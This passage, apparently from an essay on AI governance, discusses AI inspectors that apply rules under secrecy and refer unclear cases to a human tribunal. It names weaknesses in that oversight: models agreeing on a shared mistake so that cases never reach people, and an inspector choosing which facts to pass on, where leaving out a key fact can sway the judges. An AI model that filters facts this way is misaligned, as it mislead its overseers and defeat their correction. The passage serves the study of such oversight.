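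Whether this works depends on how many cases are unclear. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 pieces of work a day and the tribunal can decide 30 cases. The tribunal can keep up if a precise rule leaves 1% of the work unclear. But if a vague rule leaves half of it unclear, as many of the rules that He and colleagues tested did, the tribunal will receive 1,500 cases a day, and the AI will have to decide nearly all of them itself.

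The AI also has to recognise which cases are unclear. One method would be to run several models and send a case to the tribunal whenever they disagreed. But models can agree on a reading that people would reject. In He and colleagues' experiment, the models shared a strong preference for the broad reading of the rule about existential risk. If the models shared a mistake, the case might never reach the tribunal. To catch such mistakes, the tribunal would also need to review a random sample of cases on which the models agreed.

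Secrecy makes that review harder, because the judges need to know the facts. The AI inspector could send them a general question, such as whether the medical exception covers a model that designs both drugs and poisons, and apply their answer inside the sealed room. This would protect most of the site's secrets, but the inspector would have to choose which facts to include. Leaving out that the company had tested its model only on poisons could change the judges' answer.

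Even with these problems, an inspector that refers cases to people needs much less than full value loading. It has to predict how those people would apply a rule, and they can correct its wrong predictions, whereas a sovereign would act on its own judgment.

This advantage shrinks as the instruction gets broader. An AI needs a few definitions to predict how judges would apply a FLOP limit, but predicting what they would call dangerous requires understanding most of what they care about and how they would trade one good against another. Governments that want an inspector to make few value judgments will therefore have to give it narrow rules and accept that it will not report dangers those rules leave out.
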